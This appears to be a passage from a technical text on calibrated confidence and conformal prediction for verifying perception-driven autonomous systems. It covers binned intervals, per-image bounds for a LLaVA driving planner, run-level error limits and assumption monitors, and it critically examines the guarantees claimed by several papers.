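Measured error rates are suitable for verifying a design before deployment. For a recording, or a car that is already driving, the model needs posterior probabilities, and the detector's scores are the natural starting point. An engineer can turn each score into an interval of probabilities or a set of possible answers, which is a weaker claim than treating the score as an exact probability.

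### Intervals on binned scores

The simplest method is histogram binning with a confidence interval, rather than a single estimate, for the proportion of correct detections in each bin. If 190 of 200 detections in a bin were correct, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.91 to 0.98. Frames without a detection need their own bin, which records how often a pedestrian was present.

In an interval MDP built from a video, every frame whose score falls in this bin gets these limits on its transition to "pedestrian". With limits of 0.910 and 0.976, the probability that a pedestrian is present in every one of ten such frames is between 0.39 and 0.78. The single estimate of 0.95 gives 0.60, without showing how uncertain that figure is.

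More data narrows the range. If 1,900 of 2,000 detections were correct, the answer after ten frames would lie between 0.54 and 0.66. A model with ten bins needs all ten intervals to be right at once, so each interval must be wider. At 99.5 per cent confidence per bin, 190 correct detections out of 200 give an answer between 0.31 and 0.84.

These ranges still assume that the frames are independent, because the interval MDP multiplies the frames' probabilities even though it lets them vary within the interval. Without independence, the original interval only shows that the answer is between 0.10 and 0.98. The interval also describes the average over a bin, so the rate at dusk can lie outside it no matter how many images the engineer collects.

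Binning has a theoretical advantage over smooth recalibration curves. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) proves that a method can guarantee calibration without any assumptions about the data only if its scores divide the images into a countable number of groups, even when calibration data is unlimited. If a score can take any value between 0 and 1, each exact value may occur only once, which is too few times to measure how often the detector is right at that score. Platt scaling and temperature scaling keep the scores continuous, so they cannot have this guarantee, although they often work well in practice. The paper derives confidence intervals for binned scores, which can have the guarantee.

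### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction gives up probabilities for individual answers. It outputs a set of answers and guarantees how often such sets contain the true one. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a nonconformity score, which measures how badly an answer fits an image. A common choice is 1 minus the detector's score for that answer.
2. Calculate the nonconformity of the true answer for each of n labelled calibration images.
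3. Choose an error rate α, sort the n values, and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new image, output every answer whose nonconformity is at or below the threshold.

With 99 calibration images and an error rate of 10 per cent, the threshold is the 90th smallest value. If that value is 0.7, the set contains every class that scores at least 0.3. An image with scores of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.35 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "empty road" gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. An image that scores 0.95 for "pedestrian" gets only {pedestrian}.

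The guarantee is

P(true answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The guarantee holds for any detector, however badly calibrated, although a poor detector produces large prediction sets. As Geng and colleagues explain, it requires only that the calibration images and the new image be exchangeable. The new image's nonconformity is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100 values, so it falls among the lowest 90 at least 90 per cent of the time.

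An MDP can represent such a set. For {pedestrian, cyclist}, it has one action for each possibility, and the model checker reports the worst case. The engineer needs only one probability, the chance that a set omits the true class. Over ten frames these chances add up, so guaranteeing with probability 0.90 that all ten sets contain the true class requires an error rate of 1 per cent per frame.

The guarantee holds only if new images resemble the calibration set, so a threshold calibrated in clear weather guarantees nothing in fog. It is also an average over images. If nine images in ten are taken in daylight and the rest at dusk, prediction sets that contain the truth 95 per cent of the time in daylight and 45 per cent at dusk still meet a 90 per cent target.

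The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration images. A threshold computed from any one set of 99 images has its own long-run success rate, usually between 0.84 and 0.95 for a target of 0.90, so an engineer who uses 0.90 as a fixed lower limit in a model could be somewhat too optimistic. A larger calibration set reduces this variation.

### Does the guarantee apply to one image?

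In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) use conformal prediction to give each image its own lower bound on correctness. Their system plans driving manoeuvres with LLaVA, a vision-language model. A classifier attached to LLaVA's image encoder recognises objects such as stop signs and pedestrians. They collected about 3,000 labelled objects in 542 images from the CARLA simulator and calculated the nonconformity of each object's true class.

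For a new image, they look for the threshold at which the prediction set shrinks to the top-scoring class. This threshold is 1 minus the second-highest score. The bound is then the share of calibration objects whose nonconformity lies below it:

bound = share of calibration objects with nonconformity below (1 − second-highest score)

With class scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the threshold is 0.8. If 93 per cent of the calibration objects have a nonconformity below 0.8, the system reports that the top class is correct with probability at least 0.93.

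This does not follow from the conformal guarantee, which requires the engineer to fix the error rate before seeing the image. Here the image's own scores determine it. A small example with two classes shows what can go wrong:

| Objects | Scores | Top class correct | Reported lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 easy ones | 0.95 and 0.05 | 90 of 90 | 1.00 |
| 10 hard ones | 0.55 and 0.45 | 5 of 10 | 0.95 |

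For a hard object the threshold is 0.55. The 90 easy objects and the five correctly classified hard ones have nonconformity scores below that, which gives a bound of 0.95. This is the threshold's success rate over all 100 objects, most of which are easy, but the top class is right for only half of the hard objects. The bounds also average 0.995, which is higher than the actual accuracy of 0.95.

The robot takes another image if the perception bound is below a limit, normally 0.7. In the simulator, average accuracy rose from 0.63 with a limit of 0.5 to 0.84 with 0.7 and 0.95 with 0.9. The bound is therefore useful for selecting images, but these averages do not show whether it holds for individual images.

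A second bound covers the plan. To calibrate it, Bhatt and colleagues had LLaVA write driving plans for 400 simulated images. They translated each plan into a small state model and used the model checker NuSMV to test it against ten rules, such as waiting for pedestrians. They also asked LLaVA whether its plan obeyed the rules and recorded the probability of the answer "Y". Running NuSMV on every plan while driving would take too long, so the system compares the new plan's "Y" probability with those recorded values and executes the plan only if the resulting bound is high enough.

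The recorded values come only from plans that passed the check (as published, the formula requires them to satisfy just one of the ten rules). They show how confident LLaVA is about plans that pass, but not how often plans with a given confidence fail, which a lower bound on compliance would require.

The experiment supports using the score as a filter. After fine-tuning on simulated scenes, 4 of the plans for 50 real driving scenes broke a rule, and all four scored below the limit of 0.7, so the system would not have executed them. But at most 46 plans passed the filter, and 46 plans without a violation are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6 per cent.

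Moving from simulated to real scenes also requires the two kinds of images to be alike. To show this, the researchers compared the confidence scores of correct predictions on simulated and real images and found that their distributions matched. Because this comparison leaves out errors, the distributions could match even if a classifier were right 95 per cent of the time in simulation and 70 per cent on real roads.

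### Guarantees for whole runs

Frames from one drive are not exchangeable, because neighbouring frames resemble each other more than distant ones do. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by treating each complete run as one calibration example. The test system is a simulated car that must gather speed in a valley to climb a hill. A neural network estimates the car's position from images, and its errors depend strongly on where the car is.

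The method divides the positions into M regions and records each calibration run's largest error in each region. Conformal prediction uses these values to set an error limit for each region, which a new run exceeds with probability at most α/M. By the union bound, a new run stays within all the limits from start to finish with probability at least 1 − α. The frames in a run can depend on one another in any way, because the method uses only the run's largest error in each region.

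A verification program then computes a reachable set for each time step, which contains every position the car could reach if its errors stay within the limits. If no reachable set contains an unsafe position, at least 95 per cent of runs are safe when α is 0.05. This gives a lower bound on the satisfaction probability without assigning a probability to any single frame.

Waite and colleagues simulated 4,000 runs and used half for calibration. The table compares the widest reachable set over 90 time steps, on a track where the car starts near −0.5 and finishes at 0.45.

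| Error limits | Widest reachable set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| one limit for all positions | 0.939 | 18 minutes |
| seven regions of equal size | 0.203 | 162 minutes |
| seven regions chosen by a search algorithm | 0.115 | 87 minutes |
| a separate limit for each time step, from an earlier method | 0.225 | 17 minutes |

A single limit for all regions is nearly useless because the reachable set covers almost the whole distance to the finish. Separate limits keep large errors in one region from widening the limits elsewhere. Using few regions also reduces the data needed. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a union bound over seven regions needs 139 calibration runs to give any finite limit, while one over 90 time steps needs about 1,800.

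Geng and colleagues later let the error rate differ between regions, as long as the rates add up to α. A region with a few very large errors can then get a larger share of the 5 per cent, which lowers its limit, while the limits in easy regions rise only slightly.

The calibration images were blurred, although the network had trained on images without blur. This mismatch did not invalidate the guarantee, because the test runs had the same blur. Both sets of runs also used the same controller, so the calibration runs visited typical positions.

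The 95 per cent guarantee is still an average over starting positions. The calibration runs start between −0.55 and −0.45, but the sets in the table start between −0.51 and −0.49, which is one-fifth of that range. If all the runs that exceed the limits started in that fifth, a quarter of the runs from there would exceed them, and the guarantee would still hold overall. The theorem allows this, although Waite and colleagues do not report it happening.

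Guaranteeing a very small failure probability still takes many calibration runs. For a probability of 0.000125, as in the braking example, an engineer would need at least 7,999 runs with one region and 55,999 with seven.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing such limits into a contract between the detector and the rest of the system. The contract would state the conditions for the limits to be valid. If those conditions fail, the detector would report "unknown" instead of passing on a doubtful answer as fact.

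### Sets of concepts and answers

Neurosymbolic systems need guarantees for both their concepts and their final answers. The method by Bortolotti and colleagues builds a conformal set for the answer, with error rate α, and one for each of the k concepts, with error rate β/k. It then removes from these sets everything that contradicts the rules.

At the crossing, the answer set might be {stop}, while the concept sets leave open both whether there is a pedestrian and whether the light is red, which allows four combinations of concepts. The method removes "no pedestrian and no red light", because it would mean "go", and keeps the other three. If the rules are correct, the remaining combinations include the true one with probability at least 1 − α − β.

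The researchers set both error rates to 10 per cent, which guarantees 80 per cent. The table gives results for DeepProbLog on three of their eight datasets.

| Dataset | Most likely combination correct | Combinations before removal | Combinations after removal | True combination still included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chest X-rays | 47% | 5.3 | 2.9 | 83% |
| restaurant reviews | 18% | 75.1 | 53.5 | 83% |
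| even and odd digits | 13% | 100 | 12.1 | 90% |

On the digit data, DeepProbLog had learned the wrong concepts. The initial sets contained all 100 pairs of digits, which correctly showed that the concept scores were uninformative. A model checker given these sets would return a very wide range of satisfaction probabilities, whereas with the original scores it would return a precise and probably wrong answer. But calibrating the sets requires concept labels, which many neurosymbolic systems are designed to do without.

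Bortolotti and colleagues also offer a sound way to choose the error rate after seeing data, which replaces the usual threshold with e-values, a different measure of statistical evidence. A user can limit the size of the sets, and the method then calculates the error rate it can support. The guarantee holds on average over these calculated rates, so it does not apply to each image. When the X-ray sets were limited to two answers and five combinations of concepts, they were guaranteed to contain the correct one 82 and 77 per cent of the time on average, respectively. They did so 91 and 89 per cent of the time.

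### Guarantees for each step of an answer

*Proof-of-Perception* (Fayyazi and Akrami, 2026) applies conformal prediction to each step in a chain of reasoning. The system answers questions about documents and charts by reading text, locating objects, extracting chart values and combining the results. Each step passes on a set of candidates instead of a single guess. A controller uses these sets to decide whether to accept a result, repeat the step at higher resolution or call another tool.

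The target was 90 per cent for every step, with 8,000 to 22,000 calibration examples for each type. The measured rates ranged from 90.2 to 91.3 per cent. For final answers, the set contained the truth 88.6 per cent of the time, which Fayyazi and Akrami state their theory does not guarantee. The union bound would guarantee only 60 per cent for a chain of four steps and nothing for a chain of ten. Each step would need a rate of 97.5 per cent to guarantee 90 per cent over four steps.

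Two design choices weaken even the guarantee for each step. The system keeps at most five candidates for a piece of text and three for an object's location, so it may have to drop the true one. The controller also accepts some sets and repeats the step for others, and a guarantee averaged over all sets does not extend to the accepted ones. For example, if half of all sets list every possibility and so are always right, the other half need to be right only 80 per cent of the time to reach 90 per cent overall.

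Conformal sets reduced the share of answers without supporting evidence from 14.8 to 9.3 per cent on TextVQA, a benchmark of questions about text in photographs.

### Confidence in the assumptions of a proof

Calibrated confidences can also support a proof of safety. Ruchkin and colleagues, for example, built monitors for the assumptions behind such a proof. For their simulated hill-climbing car, one assumption limits the starting position and sensor noise, and the other requires the hill to be no steeper than in the model. Each monitor turns recent observations into a confidence that its assumption holds. The researchers recalibrate both confidences with Platt scaling and then combine them.

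Their theorem about the product has four conditions:

- the largest calibration error of each monitor has a known limit;
- once the product is known, the two assumptions are independent of each other;
- once a monitor's output is known, the product adds no information about that monitor's assumption;
- knowing the product does not make either monitor's output more variable.

The third condition fails if one monitor's output gives information about the other's assumption. At the crossing, detecting a wet road is also evidence that the camera's view is poor. Ruchkin and colleagues found the independence condition approximately true in their tests. They could not prove the last condition in general, but it held in every experiment.

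Under these conditions, the earlier limit on the product's ECE applies. The guarantee for individual values does not need the last condition, and it is much stronger at high confidence. With perfectly calibrated monitors, the probability that both assumptions hold is at least 0.90 when the product is 0.95, but the guaranteed minimum is only 0.25 when the product is 0.5. A weighted average of the confidences is worse in theory because the limit on its ECE is never below 0.5.

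The proof of safety then shows that the system is safe whenever the assumptions hold, so safety is at least as likely as the assumptions. The combined confidence therefore cannot overestimate the probability of safety by more than it overestimates the probability that the assumptions hold. It can underestimate safety, because a system may stay safe even when an assumption fails. When an assumption failed, the car stayed safe in 18 per cent of cases. The second test system, an underwater vehicle that has to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, did so in 6 per cent.

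The researchers tested the monitors on 2,002 runs of the car and 194 runs of the vehicle. The table compares the monitors' confidence with how often the system was safe. "Largest excess" is the most that confidence exceeded the observed frequency in any of ten bins.

| Confidence used | Car: ECE | Car: largest excess | Vehicle: ECE | Vehicle: largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first monitor alone | 0.285 | 0.456 | 0.111 | 0.316 |
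| second monitor alone | 0.241 | 0.436 | 0.239 | 0.317 |
| weighted average | 0.223 | 0.467 | 0.188 | 0.417 |
| product | 0.129 | 0.180 | 0.107 | 0.184 |
| logistic regression on both | 0.129 | −0.018 | 0.079 | 0.143 |

The product was clearly better than the weighted average, as the theory suggests. It also separated safe from unsafe situations fairly well, giving a randomly chosen safe moment a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one 78 per cent of the time for the car and 82 per cent for the vehicle. That separation is good enough for an early warning, but an average error above 0.10 is far too large for a transition probability in a model of rare failures.

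Ruchkin and colleagues also tried to make the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence four times as heavily as underconfidence during recalibration. For the vehicle, the product then underestimated safety in every bin, but its ECE rose from 0.107 to 0.310. For the car, the largest excess fell only from 0.180 to 0.176 because the second monitor became more overconfident when its confidence was 0.9 or higher.
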